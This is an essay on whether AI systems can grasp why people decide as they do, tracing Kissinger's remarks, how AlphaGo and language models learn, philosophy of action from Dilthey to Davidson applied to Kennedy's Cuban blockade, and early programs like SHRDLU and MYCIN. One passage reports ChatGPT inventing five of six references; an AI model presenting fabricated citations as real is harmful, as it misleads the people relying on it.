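# Whether AI systems can grasp the reasons behind human decisions

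## Kissinger's claim and what it could mean

Whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can grasp the reasons behind human decisions is a question for philosophy and psychology as much as for computer science. A remark attributed to Henry Kissinger (1923–2023) holds that AI "doesn't know why we made the decisions we made". Kissinger was national security adviser and secretary of state under the American presidents Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford, and he took up the subject of AI in his nineties. AI systems already forecast what people will choose, recommend who should get a loan, and write explanations of past decisions on request. Whether the remark is true of these systems depends a good deal on what it means.

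The wording has no firm source. It does not appear in Kissinger's best-known essay on AI, *How the Enlightenment Ends*, in The Atlantic (2018), or in two conversations from 2021, TIME's *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade* and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology*. It is also absent from two long transcripts from the spring of 2023. He discussed language models at some length in The Economist's *A conversation with Henry Kissinger* (2023), and he did not mention AI at The Economic Club of New York (2023). A broadcast or one of his books may still contain the sentence, but for now it is only attributed to him. His documented views do not fully match the remark.

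### What Kissinger argued

Kissinger became interested in AI through a conference lecture about a program that played the board game Go. He had meant to skip the session, but Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, persuaded him to return to the room.

Two passages of the essay in The Atlantic come close to the attributed remark. In one, Kissinger warned that AI would misread human instructions because of its "inherent lack of context". His example was Tay, a chatbot designed to make friendly conversation in the language of a 19-year-old girl, which produced racist and sexist output. He asked how far people could enable AI to understand the context behind its instructions. The context missing in this example is what the people giving the instructions took for granted and what purpose they had in mind.

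The other passage is more general. Kissinger wrote that algorithms are mathematical interpretations of observed data and "do not explain the underlying reality that produces them". If the data are human choices, that reality includes people's reasons for making them, though Kissinger did not draw this conclusion himself. He came nearer to it when he wrote that people had played Go partly to win and partly to learn strategies that might be useful elsewhere in life, whereas a program "knows only one purpose: to win". This concerns the program's own goal and leaves open whether a program could find out the human players' goals.

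The attributed remark concerns machines' ignorance of humans, but Kissinger far more often complained that people do not know why a machine reached its conclusion. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Schmidt described how scientists at MIT had used neural networks to search 100 million compounds and had found a new antibiotic, halicin. Kissinger cut in, "But they didn't know why." He went on to say that the scientists knew that the drug worked and knew the procedure that had led them to it, but could not have constructed it without the machine. He told TIME that with AI in general, "you come up with a conclusion which is correct. But you don't know why." In 2023 he spoke to The Economist of a public surrounded by machines that "act on a basis that is not understood".

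Kissinger also raised a third question, whether a machine can explain its own choices. In the 2018 essay he imagined a driverless car that must hit either a grandparent or a child. If someone asked the car for its rationale, he thought, an honest answer would be either that it did not know or that people would not understand. The nearest published wording to the remark is Schmidt's. He told the Council audience that AI is imprecise "in the sense it doesn't know why it did something", like a teenager. At the same event, Kissinger quoted a language program's reply to a question about its motivations. The program had disclaimed ethical principles and feelings and said that it operated by "language principles". Kissinger took the reply more or less at face value, which seems too generous, because the program generated that sentence about itself in the same way as any other.

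These complaints are independent. A simple scoring formula can print the exact grounds for each of its outputs without containing any information about why people act as they do. Conversely, a system might work out why a general retreated even if its builders have no idea how it did so. Most of Kissinger's examples are evidence that AI is opaque, so they do little to support his claim.

Kissinger also had no settled view of what the machines understand. In *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, published in The Wall Street Journal in 2023, he, Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher called ChatGPT "incapable of understanding in the human sense", but in the same paragraph credited it with "nonobvious psychological inferences". In April 2023, he told The Economist that the new machines "understand more than humans ever originally conceived".

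### How AlphaGo and language models learn

Part of the difficulty is that Kissinger formed his ideas on one kind of system and later applied them to another. The program in the lecture was AlphaGo, which he said received the rules of Go and then taught itself by playing countless games against itself. His account omits that DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory that built AlphaGo, first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players from records of their games. The program then played against versions of itself, while the training procedure adjusted its numerical settings to make moves from won games more probable and moves from lost games less probable. Kissinger's description better fits AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that started from the rules alone and, as he reported, mastered chess in a few hours of self-play.

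A record of a Go game is an outcome record, which contains what someone decided and in what circumstances, but not why. AlphaGo's training started with such records of human games. AlphaZero's training included no human decisions, so it had none to understand or misunderstand.

At MIT in February 2019, Kissinger marvelled that some self-driving cars inch forward at a stoplight: "Where do they learn that? That's not in their instructions." *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration*, in the student newspaper The Tech, added that either engineers had programmed the cars to do it or the cars had learned it from data on other drivers. Those drivers may have inched forward to see past a van, to get away first, or out of impatience. Recorded positions and speeds are another outcome record, and a car that learns from them can copy the inching without having any of these motives.

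Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, learn from text. Developers collect an enormous amount of it and cut it into pieces, which are words or parts of words. The model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers. It receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece that could come next. The training procedure then shifts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the piece that did come next. After a very large number of these corrections, the model can continue almost any text. In a second stage, which The Wall Street Journal essay also describes, people give feedback on the model's answers, and developers use it to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Developers have also trained more recent models by trial and error on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming. This is somewhat closer to the way AlphaGo learned.

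The difference in training material matters most for the remark. Game records contain moves, whereas a large body of text contains court judgments, minutes, letters, memoirs and quarrels, in which people say why they did things, or why they think somebody else did. The goal of training differs too. AlphaGo was trained to win, and a finished game has a clear winner. A language model is first trained to produce text that resembles what people write, and text can resemble that closely and still be false. When Kissinger and his co-authors asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's thoughts on technology, all six had plausible topics and outlets, but five of the titles were invented and the sixth was real but had the wrong date.

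### A refused loan

"Why did he decide that?" can mean several different things, which an example helps to distinguish. In this invented case, a baker asks a bank for 40,000 dollars to open a second shop, and the loan officer refuses. The file lists the baker's income, her debts and the amount she wanted, but the only word about the decision is "refused".

Suppose that repayments on older debts already take half of the baker's income. That is a normative reason for refusing the loan, meaning a consideration that counts in favour of an action whether or not the agent acted on it. There may also be normative reasons for lending, such as a signed contract to supply a local school, in an appendix that the officer never opened.

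The officer acted as he did because he thought that bakeries lose trade in the summer and that she would miss her payments in August, not because of her debts. This was his motivating reason, the consideration he in fact acted on. A motivating reason can be a bad one, and it can rest on a mistake. Perhaps this bakery sells as much in August as in December.

Her application was also the thirtieth of the day. A cause of a decision is anything that helped bring it about, including things that the agent did not treat as reasons. If the officer would have read the application more patiently at nine in the morning and approved it, his tiredness is one of the causes of the refusal, even though he never counted it as a point against the baker.

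When she phones, he tells her that she offered too little collateral. This stated reason is also a rationalisation if collateral played no part in his decision. He need not be lying, since by then he may well believe it.

A single consideration can be a reason in all of these senses. If the officer had noticed the debts, refused because of them and told the baker so, "Why did he refuse?" would have had one answer. In the case as described, it has at least four. Anyone who claims that AI does or does not know why people decide as they do therefore has to specify which kind of reason they mean. The interesting dispute is mostly about motivating reasons. A competent stranger could assess the normative reasons, meaning how strong the case for lending was, from the full application without knowing anything about the officer. Stated reasons only have to be looked up, if somebody wrote them down.

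### Three readings of the remark

Taken as a claim about data, the remark means that the records AI learns from contain what people decided but not why. This is true of the bank's file, traffic recordings and game records. It is false as a general statement, because reasons are easy to find in the text that language models learn from. For example, a table of Kissinger's positions on Ukraine would show that he opposed its entry into NATO, the Western military alliance, and that by 2023 he supported it. In the transcript in The Economist, he explains that he changed his position because Russia was no longer the conventional threat it had been, and because Ukraine would come out of the war heavily armed under inexperienced leaders, whom the alliance could keep from acting alone. A model trained on that transcript could learn from his stated reasons as well as from the change itself.

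A narrower version of the claim is still defensible. Four weeks later, at The Economic Club of New York, Kissinger again wanted Ukraine in the alliance, but this time he put the need to protect it from Russian attack first and the need to restrain it second. He may have had both reasons all along and ordered them to suit the audience. Neither transcript shows which mattered more to him. A defender of the remark can therefore say that the records contain the reasons people state but leave out the ones that motivate them. Refuting that requires evidence, beyond the presence of the word "because" in the training text, that people state their reasons accurately often enough to learn from, or that other material in the records makes up for the inaccurate statements.

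The claim about method is that learning statistical patterns cannot recover reasons, even from complete records. Kissinger's sentence about algorithms and the "underlying reality" makes this kind of claim, but as written it would also count against Newton's law of gravitation, which is itself a mathematical interpretation of observed data. Anyone who defends the claim has to say what a physicist or a historian has that a pattern-learning system lacks.

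Identifiability is a promising place to look. An explanation is identifiable if the available kind of data, in unlimited quantity, could single it out from its rivals. Imagine one loan officer who refuses everybody whose repayments exceed 40 per cent of income, and another who refuses every seasonal business. If the seasonal businesses among the bank's applicants are exactly the ones with repayments above that limit, the two officers refuse the same people. A million more files of the same sort would not distinguish the two rules, but one application from a seasonal business without debts would. A human auditor who had only the files would have the same problem, because the files lack the right cases. Identifiability is therefore an argument against machine learning in particular only if people can learn the officer's reason in some way that a pattern-learning system cannot.

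Next-word training poses a separate problem because it teaches a model to predict the reasons people usually write down. After "The bank refused the loan because", people often write about collateral and rarely about the loan officer being tired. A model could become excellent at predicting what people write, and know a great deal about the reasons they give, yet remain a poor guide to why a particular officer refused a loan.

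To refute the claim about method, someone would have to build a system that learned only from patterns and reliably identifies motivating reasons in difficult cases. The investigators would need to know the reason independently, for instance by setting up the decision themselves and varying one consideration at a time. The reason should not appear in any text the system has seen, and the obvious guess should be wrong. The system should also correctly predict what the officer would have done without his reason, for example if he had known that the bakery was busy all summer. If any one system failed, that would prove much less, since a different system, or the same one with better data, might succeed.

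The claim about machines is that a data-processing system cannot grasp a reason at all and can only produce the words of somebody who did. Even a perfect result on such a test would not refute it. Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher assert something of this kind in The Wall Street Journal, but they do so in a subordinate clause and offer little support beyond the fact that the model works by pattern recognition. Their qualification, "in the human sense", also leaves room for a machine that understands reasons in some other way.

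A test score alone cannot refute the claim about machines, because its defenders already concede that machines may give the right answers. A refutation needs an account of what it is to grasp a reason, and evidence that some machine fits the account. Perhaps grasping the loan officer's reason means being able to tell which other applicants he would turn down on the same ground, see that steady August sales would remove that ground, and judge whether it was a good one in the first place. In that case, a machine that can do these things grasps the reason, and the claim is false. Or perhaps grasping a reason also takes intentionality (the property of a mental state or symbol of being about something), or a life in which going bankrupt is a thing to fear. Then a critic of the claim must show that a machine could have what is missing, or that grasping a reason does not require it. Long before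 anyone built an electronic computer, philosophers disagreed over whether understanding an action differs in kind from explaining its causes.

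## How philosophers and historians explained actions by reasons, 1883–1963

Much of that older dispute was about history. Historians explain the decisions of people they can usually no longer question, and between 1883 and 1963 philosophers disagreed about what such an explanation has to contain. Their answers are easier to compare when applied to a single decision, such as US President John F. Kennedy's choice of a naval blockade of Cuba over an air strike in October 1962.

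### Kennedy's choice and its records

On 14 October 1962 an American spy plane photographed sites in Cuba where Soviet troops were preparing to station nuclear missiles. Kennedy heard about them two days later. For the rest of the week he and a group of advisers argued mainly about two responses. An air strike might destroy the missiles, but it would kill Soviet soldiers and could miss some of the launchers. A blockade would stop further shipments without removing what had already arrived. Kennedy chose the blockade and announced it on television on 22 October under the milder name of "quarantine". On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles.

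An outcome record of this decision would list the missiles, the forces on both sides, the options and the order that Kennedy gave. Many different motives could have led to the same record. He may have feared a nuclear war, or a Soviet move against West Berlin, the Western-held part of the city, deep inside communist East Germany. He may have doubted that the bombers would hit everything, or disliked the idea of a surprise attack on a small country. Congressional elections were due on 6 November, and he may have wanted to look firm without starting a war.

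Further evidence comes from Kennedy's secret recordings, made with hidden microphones he had ordered that summer for the Cabinet Room and the Oval Office. Almost none of his advisers knew about them. At the first meeting, on 16 October, he said the United States was certainly going to take out the missiles. Three days later he told the military chiefs that an attack on Cuba would give the Soviet Union an opening to seize Berlin, leaving him no answer except nuclear weapons. On 22 October, after the decision, he told advisers that a quick strike had tempted him until the day before, but that he had given it up because it looked like another Pearl Harbor and would not even destroy all the missiles.

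The recordings therefore show Kennedy changing his mind and some of the considerations he voiced as he did so. But the decisive meetings, on 20 and 21 October, took place in the White House residence, where he had no microphones, so historians have only written notes of them. Kennedy also knew he was being taped, and most of the other participants did not.

Early published accounts of the Cuban missile crisis omitted an important assurance about the 15 nuclear missiles that the United States had in Turkey, on the Soviet Union's border. According to the minutes of the meeting on 20 October 1962, President Kennedy accepted that he would at some point have to offer to remove them if the Soviets raised the subject. On 27 October his brother Robert, the attorney general, privately assured the Soviet ambassador that they would be gone within months, provided that Moscow kept quiet about it. Two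 books by former aides, Theodore Sorensen's *Kennedy* and Arthur Schlesinger's *A Thousand Days*, came out in 1965 without this assurance. Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir, *Thirteen Days* (1969), mentions a conversation about the missiles but denies that there was a bargain. Sorensen, who had edited the memoir, admitted in 1989 that Robert Kennedy's diaries had been explicit about the deal and that he had cut this out.

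The assurance came at the end of the crisis, but it also bears on the choice of the blockade. If Kennedy was already willing on 20 October to give up the missiles in Turkey, the blockade may have appealed to him partly because it left time for a bargain. Readers of the 1965 books had no reason to consider that motive.

### Dilthey and Weber on understanding people

The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911) gave the dispute much of its vocabulary. In his *Introduction to the Human Sciences* of 1883, he argued that history, law, economics, psychology and the other studies of human life could not simply copy physics. Physics succeeds because it leaves out much of what people experience and describes an abstract world of atoms and vibrations. Someone who studies human affairs has to consider many sides of a situation at once, including people's values and the rules they live by, and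 the more facts an explanation has to connect, the narrower its scope becomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Dilthey* (2008), he thought there might be causal laws of economic growth or of literary development, but no law of human progress as a whole.

Dilthey drew his best-known contrast in an essay of 1894. People explain nature by intellect alone, he wrote, but they understand one another "through the cooperation of all the powers of the mind", including feeling and willing. On this view, having been frightened, or having had to choose between two bad options, helps a historian understand Kennedy in a way that facts alone cannot. Dilthey also regarded an individual as a point where many forces intersect. To understand Kennedy, the historian would also have to know about the Cold War alliances, the workings of the presidency, and the failed invasion of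 Cuba in April 1961, after which Kennedy trusted his military advisers less.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dilthey did not ban causal explanation from the human sciences, though later writers often turned this contrast into such a ban. He also changed his mind about understanding. From 1900 he held that inner experience is not enough, and that people understand even themselves less through introspection than through what they say and do in a particular historical setting. On this view, the tapes and minutes carry more weight than Kennedy's private sense of his own motives. The later view is also easier to extend to a machine than his 1894 view, because anything that can process language has access to records of what people said and did, though Dilthey himself assumed that the interpreter would be a person with a life to draw on.

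Max Weber (1864–1920), one of the founders of sociology, wanted explanations of action to rest on both interpretation and causal evidence. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death, he defined sociology as a science that interprets social action and thereby explains its course and effects. One of his examples is a man chopping wood. Anyone can see what the man is doing, but to understand why, an observer has to connect the chopping with a motive. The man may be working for a wage, stocking up on fuel for himself, or working off a fit of rage.

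Weber then set two standards for a correct explanation. The motive has to make the action intelligible, and there has to be evidence that such a motive tends to lead to such an action. Without that evidence, even a convincing interpretation remains a hypothesis. Weber also did not count even an exact statistical regularity as understanding if nobody could connect it with an intelligible motive.

For evidence of causes, he recommended comparing cases that differ in the one relevant respect. Where history offers none, he recommended a thought experiment in which the historian removes one motive and works out what would probably have happened. Kennedy's worry about Berlin makes his choice easy to understand, but there is less evidence that it caused the choice. He favoured a strike on 16 October and was arguing from the danger to Berlin by 19 October. That order fits the explanation, but in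 between he had also learned of sites for longer-range missiles and heard several advisers turn against a surprise attack. A historian who imagines the situation without Berlin still has to guess whether these other considerations would have been enough to change Kennedy's mind.

### Collingwood's re-enactment of thought

R. G. Collingwood (1889–1943), an Oxford philosopher and expert on Roman Britain, went further than Dilthey or Weber in separating history from natural science. In *The Idea of History* (1946), he distinguished the outside of an action from its inside. The outside of Kennedy's decision is the warships taking up positions in the Atlantic. The inside is the thought that the order expressed, which is what the historian is looking for. Collingwood wrote that "to discover that thought is already to understand it", a sentence William Dray quotes in *Laws and Explanation in History*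 (1957).

According to Collingwood, the historian discovers the thought behind an action by thinking it again. To understand a Roman emperor's edict, one of his examples, the historian has to envisage the situation the emperor was trying to deal with, as well as read the words, then consider the possible ways of dealing with it and see the grounds for choosing one of them. In doing so, the historian goes through the same reasoning as the emperor. Collingwood meant "the same" literally. Two people who follow a proof in Euclid think one thought, even if they live centuries apart and have quite different sensations. He restricted re-enactment to thought because sensations can't be repeated in this way. Anyone can think through Kennedy's argument that bombing Cuba would expose Berlin, and that losing Berlin would leave him to choose between using nuclear weapons and doing nothing, but nobody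 can have his headache again. The historian also judges the argument while rethinking it, and may find it weak.

Collingwood held that a historian who knows the thought behind an action has already explained it. On his account, a law stating that presidents in such a position usually choose blockades would add nothing, because laws are useful where people can only observe things from outside. Physicists need laws because perceiving an event is not the same as understanding it.

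Historians have no obvious way to tell a re-enacted thought from an invented one. Collingwood sometimes wrote as if understanding came all at once. The philosopher W. H. Walsh objected that historians have to interpret evidence, and that they rely at least tacitly on general truths about people when they do. The tapes need this kind of interpretation. When Kennedy told the generals about Berlin, he may have been stating his motivating reason, or he may have picked the argument most likely to impress them. Collingwood's method also misses causes of a decision that were not thoughts. Kennedy had chronic back pain and took several drugs every day. If these affected his judgment, Collingwood would have left the matter to psychologists.

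### Hempel's general laws

Carl Hempel (1905–1997), a German-born philosopher of science who had emigrated to the United States, denied that history needed any method of its own. In his article *The Function of General Laws in History* (1942), he argued that an explanation has the same logical form whatever its subject. It is an argument with two groups of premises:

- C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ: statements that certain conditions held at certain times and places
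- L₁, L₂, …, Lₘ: general laws, according to which an event of kind E occurs whenever conditions of these kinds hold
- Therefore: an event of kind E occurred.

The conclusion has to follow logically from the premises, and both groups of premises need reasonably good evidence. Twenty years later, in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, Hempel (1962) called this pattern the covering-law model, its current name by then, and distinguished deductive explanations from inductive ones. Inductive explanations use statistical laws, which make the event probable without guaranteeing it.

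Hempel knew that historians hardly ever state the general laws behind their explanations. One reason he gave was that the laws are too familiar to mention. Karl Popper, who claimed to have put forward this model of explanation first, illustrated the point with the partition of Poland in 1772. A historian who points out that Poland could not resist Russia, Prussia and Austria together is tacitly relying on the law that, of two armies equally well armed and led, the hugely outnumbered one never wins. Hempel's other reason was that historians often cannot state their laws precisely enough for the laws to be true. They then provide an "explanation sketch", which further research would have to fill in.

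Directly answering Dilthey's followers and Collingwood, he argued that imagining oneself in Kennedy's place may suggest a good hypothesis but is not enough for an explanation, because the hypothesis may be false however natural it feels. Nor is it necessary, since a historian who cannot imagine being a paranoid ruler can still explain some of that ruler's actions from what psychologists know about paranoia.

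For the blockade, the conditions would include the missiles, the exposed position of Berlin and the air force's doubts about destroying every launcher. The law might then be that a leader who faces such a threat and cannot safely remove it by force always chooses a limited measure first. That law is false. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, sat in the same discussions and still wanted to bomb, and he would presumably have done so as president. A Hempelian can add conditions about Kennedy's caution and his experience in 1961, but each addition leaves fewer cases under the law. Soon the only known case is the decision the law was supposed to explain, so nobody can test the law independently. A statistical law helps somewhat, since LeMay could then be an exception, but somebody still has to find enough comparable crises to estimate the probability.

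Philosophers long debated Hempel's *The Function of General Laws in History*. The retrospective *Hempel after 70 years* (2012) calls that debate fruitless. This seems too harsh, because Dray arrived at a much clearer account of what historians do by trying to say what was wrong with Hempel's scheme.

### Dray's answer

Dray, a Canadian philosopher, thought Hempel was wrong to treat putting oneself in another person's place as just a way to find a hypothesis. Dray considered it a condition that an explanation of an action has to meet. The historian must show that what the agent did was "the thing to have done" for the reasons given, which is different from showing that people generally do it. Dray called this a rational explanation.

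His main example comes from the historian G. M. Trevelyan. In the summer of 1688, Louis XIV of France eased his military pressure on Holland, which left the Dutch leader William of Orange free to invade England. Trevelyan called this the greatest mistake of Louis's life. He explained that Louis was annoyed with the English king, James II, but had also calculated that William's landing would start a long civil war, during which France could conquer Europe at leisure. No civil war followed, but the explanation still works because easing the pressure would have been sensible if Louis had been right about England.

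Dray thought a historian could explain an action by constructing such a calculation even if the agent never recited it, for instance the one the agent would have gone through with more time. The historian begins with the obvious considerations and, if the action still makes no sense, looks for evidence of unusual beliefs, aims or principles until it does. Each addition needs positive evidence, such as letters, speeches or dispatches. A reason the agent stated explains the action only if the historian can see how it would count in favour of the action from the agent's point of view.

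LeMay believed that a blockade would look like appeasement and lead to war on worse terms, and given that belief, a strike was the thing to do. Kennedy believed that a strike would endanger Berlin and leave some missiles intact. On Dray's account, both recommendations have rational explanations even though they are opposite. For Hempel, however, each man is a counterexample to any simple law that covers the other. Dray argued that a rational explanation appeals to a principle of action, such as "Do not start a war that you cannot finish quickly". People often break such a principle without making it false, because it is about what to do, not what everybody does. Dray allowed that some behaviour has no rationale, in which case, he wrote, "We give reasons if we can, and turn to empirical laws if we must."

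In a 1961 address, Hempel pointed out that Dray's account shows that an action was reasonable in the circumstances but does not show why the agent performed it, since people often fail to do the reasonable thing. He proposed adding a premise that the agent was disposed to act rationally at the time, and a generalisation about what rational agents do in such situations. This would turn Dray's explanation back into a covering-law explanation.

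The Turkish missiles raise a similar difficulty. A reader in 1965 could follow Kennedy's calculation from Sorensen's book, conclude that the blockade was the sensible choice, and feel no need to look further. Dray would reply that new evidence can always upset such an explanation, and he did say that a calculation we can follow may still be wrong. But his account does not explain what makes one satisfying calculation correct and another merely satisfying, and without that we cannot say how an explanation differs from a good rationalisation.

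### Anscombe's question "Why?"

In the same year as Dray's book, the British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe (1919–2001) published *Intention*, a short and difficult work about what makes an action intentional. She argued that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, the sense in which a positive answer gives the agent's reason for acting. "Because I wanted to frighten him" is such an answer. A man who jumps at a sudden noise can say what made him jump, but he is naming a cause and not a reason. The question does not apply if the agent can truthfully reply, "I didn't know I was doing that." It still applies if the answer is "For no particular reason," just as the question of how much money is in a pocket still applies if the answer is "None."

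Whether the question "Why?" applies depends on how one describes the action. Anscombe imagined a man who pumps water into a house by moving a handle up and down. Someone has contaminated the water, so he is also poisoning the people inside. This is one action under several descriptions, and if the man does not know about the poison, he is not intentionally poisoning anybody. If he does know and means to kill them, asking "Why?" repeatedly reveals an order in what he does. He moves the handle to pump the water, and pumps the water to poison the household.

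The blockade has the same structure. Kennedy sent warships to stop Soviet freighters, and he wanted to stop them to put pressure on Khrushchev without attacking Cuba. The answers about Berlin explain why he avoided an attack. But the ships enforcing the blockade also dropped small signalling charges near a Soviet submarine that had a nuclear torpedo on board. Nobody in Washington knew about the torpedo, so "Why did you harass a nuclear-armed submarine?" has no answer of the kind Anscombe was after. A historian who asked it would be looking for a motive that did not exist. Anyone looking for the reason for a decision first has to describe the decision as the agent saw it, and a record of outcomes may not describe it that way.

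Anscombe also held that agents normally know what they are doing, and why, without observing themselves. On her account, Kennedy knew his decision in a way that no historian could. Like most of her contemporaries, she did not think that reasons are ordinary causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers at the time were convinced that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite Gilbert's decision as a cause of his kneeling.

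### Davidson on reasons as causes

*Actions, Reasons, and Causes*, a 1963 article by the American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003), soon ended that consensus. Davidson first argued that a reason for acting consists of wanting, or otherwise favouring, actions of a certain kind and believing that this action is of that kind. Kennedy, for example, wanted to give the Soviet Union no excuse to take Berlin, and he believed that a blockade would give it less of one than a strike would. Dray could agree up to this point, since Kennedy's desire and belief show what favoured the blockade from his point of view.

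A person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without performing it for that reason. Kennedy may have cared about Berlin and seen that the blockade would protect it, yet have chosen the blockade because of the November elections. The Berlin reason would be just as good, and the action would fit it just as well, so something besides the fit must make a reason his motivating reason. Davidson proposed that the motivating reason is the one that caused the action. His argument relies on the lack of a better candidate. It does not prove that the link is causal, but anyone who denies that it is still has to explain what else "because" could mean when someone acts because of a reason.

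Davidson's opponents argued, among other objections, that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, and that wanting to turn on the light is not logically distinct from turning it on. Davidson replied that this confuses events with descriptions of them. The sentence "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic alone, but it still describes one event causing another.

Another objection was that causes involve laws, and nobody knows any strict laws that connect reasons with actions. Davidson agreed that there were none, and he did not expect psychologists to find any by refining common sense. But he argued that someone who sees a stone break a window knows what broke it without being able to say which blows break which windows. In his view, a causal claim implies that some law covers the two events under some description, perhaps a neurological or physical one, and the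 law need not mention wanting or deciding. He could therefore agree with Hempel that explanations by reasons are causal without requiring historians to supply laws.

Another apparent objection to Davidson was that people know their own reasons without gathering evidence, whereas they usually need evidence to learn about causes. Davidson accepted that people usually have no evidence for their own reasons, but pointed out that they can still be wrong about them. Someone who poisons a suffering man may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be mistaken about which desire led to the act. Psychologists have since tested by experiment how often people make such mistakes. What Kennedy said on 22 October is therefore good but not conclusive evidence about his reasons.

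Causation is not quite enough either. *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (Speaks, 2004), a set of course notes on the article, explains that Davidson gave only necessary conditions for acting on a reason. Ten years after the article, Davidson published the standard example of why they are not sufficient. In the philosopher Bill Brewer's retelling, an exhausted climber is holding her partner on a rope. She wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and suddenly realises that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves her so much that her grip loosens and he falls. Her desire and belief were a reason to release him, and they caused her to do it, but she did not do it for that reason, or even intentionally.

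Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Suppose Kennedy has two orders on his desk, one for a strike and one for a blockade, and has decided on the strike. The thought of losing Berlin then upsets him so badly that he signs the wrong order. His fear for Berlin would have caused the blockade and been a good reason for one, but it would not be the reason for which he acted. Checking only what would have happened without the fear would not reveal the problem, because without it he would have signed the order for the strike. The reason has to cause the action "in the right way", and Davidson did not believe anyone could spell out in general what the right way is. Some philosophers think his starting point was wrong. Hieronymi (2011) argues in *Reasons for Action* that his account has caused confusion about reasons, and offers another meant to preserve the proper role of the agent's own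 reasons in explaining her actions.

### What each view requires of a machine

If Hempel was right, a machine may need only patterns, provided they are laws, or at least well-tested statistical generalisations, about decisions. A system that had found such patterns in how leaders behave under threat, and could derive the blockade from them and the facts of October 1962, would know, in the only sense Hempel recognised, why Kennedy chose it, even if the system had never felt fear. A language model that had learned from the books of 1965 how writers usually explained the blockade would have found a pattern in books about Kennedy, and its explanation would leave out Turkey because theirs did.

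On Collingwood's view, a machine could not understand a decision just by learning patterns, however many, because patterns belong to the outside of the action. It would have to think Kennedy's thought, which includes seeing the danger to Berlin as a point against bombing. Collingwood's argument rules out prediction as a substitute for thinking, but leaves open whether a machine can think. Dray's requirement is easier to check. A machine would have to work through the agent's calculation and notice when a stated reason would not have supported the decision, even given the agent's odd beliefs.

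If Davidson is right, neither a correct forecast nor a sensible calculation is enough to show that a machine has grasped Kennedy's reason. The machine would also need evidence that the worry about Berlin moved him, and moved him in the right way, when he had several other reasons for the same choice. Some evidence of this kind exists. Kennedy said that he had kept the strike in mind until 21 October, and on that day the general who would have commanded it told him that it would probably not destroy every missile. The timing suggests that the air force's doubts mattered a good deal to him, perhaps more than Berlin did. Nobody can test what he would have chosen if the general had promised to destroy every missile, so a machine would have to argue from the same tapes and notes as a historian.

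## Programs that answered "why" questions, and Searle's Chinese room, 1966–1990

In the 1960s and 1970s, computer scientists wrote programs that could answer typed questions in English, including some "why" questions. A few explained their own actions, and others explained the actions of characters in stories. Because people had written the rules by hand, anyone with the code could trace where an answer came from.

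### SHRDLU's record of its own goals

Winograd's 1971 MIT thesis, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, described SHRDLU, a program that answered questions and carried out commands in ordinary English. SHRDLU moved a simulated robot arm around a small world of blocks and pyramids.

In the best-known dialogue, the user asks for a stack made of two red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid. *SHRDLU the Robot*, a commented transcript, explains that a green pyramid was sitting on one of the red blocks, so the program had to move it first. Later the user asks why it picked up the pyramid. "To get rid of it," SHRDLU replies. The user keeps asking why, and SHRDLU answers in turn that it did this to clear the red cube, cleared the cube to put it on a large green one, did that to build the stack, and built the stack because the user had asked for it.

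SHRDLU carried out a command by breaking it into smaller goals, down to single movements of the arm, and it kept the resulting tree of goals. *Winograd's SHRDLU*, another annotated transcript, traces the program's answers to "why?" questions to this tree. Each "why?" moves one level up, until the program reaches the user's command at the top.

The series resembles the one in Anscombe's example of the man at the pump. SHRDLU also avoids the problem that Davidson raised about people, because the goal of clearing the red cube was both a reason to move the pyramid and the cause of the movement. A person who gives a reason may be rationalising, but SHRDLU took its answer from the same record that had controlled the arm. Schmidt's complaint that AI "doesn't know why it did something" therefore does not apply to SHRDLU, at least if knowing why means being able to report the actual cause.

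SHRDLU had no such record for anybody else, and it contained nothing about why a person might want a stack of blocks.

Medical programs offered the same kind of explanation for a practical purpose. Edward Shortliffe developed MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on treating infections. In the Canadian Society for Computational Studies of Intelligence's *Proceedings of the Third Biennial Conference* (1980), he wrote that doctors want to know the basis for a consultant's advice so they can decide for themselves whether to follow it. MYCIN could therefore display the rules it had used.

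But many of these rules contained the experts' conclusions without their reasons. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), William Clancey, who tried to turn MYCIN into a teaching program, gave the example of a rule that excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. Doctors follow that rule because the drug discolours growing teeth, but MYCIN had no information about teeth. It could report why it had rejected tetracycline, but not why a doctor would. The claim about data was true of MYCIN, although the missing reason was in the textbooks.

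### Scripts, plans and a stock-car race

To explain what people do, a program needs information about them. In *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975), Roger Schank, a computer scientist at Yale, and his colleague Robert Abelson, a psychologist, proposed supplying it as scripts for everyday situations and plans for new ones.

A script is a stored description of a routine. The restaurant script has standard roles, such as a waiter, standard props, such as a menu, and a usual order of events (Bower, Black and Turner, 1979). SAM was the Yale program that applied scripts to stories. If a story mentioned only that John went to a restaurant, ordered lobster and left a large tip, SAM matched these sentences to the restaurant script and filled in the steps between them. It could then answer that John ate the lobster.

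Schank (1980), in *Language and Memory*, called scripts "prepackaged sequences of causal chains". They can answer "why" questions about steps within a routine, such as why a customer reads the menu (to choose a meal). But one of the main problems Schank named was why somebody is following the script at all. The restaurant script is the same whether the customer is hungry or is having lunch with a man he hopes will hire him.

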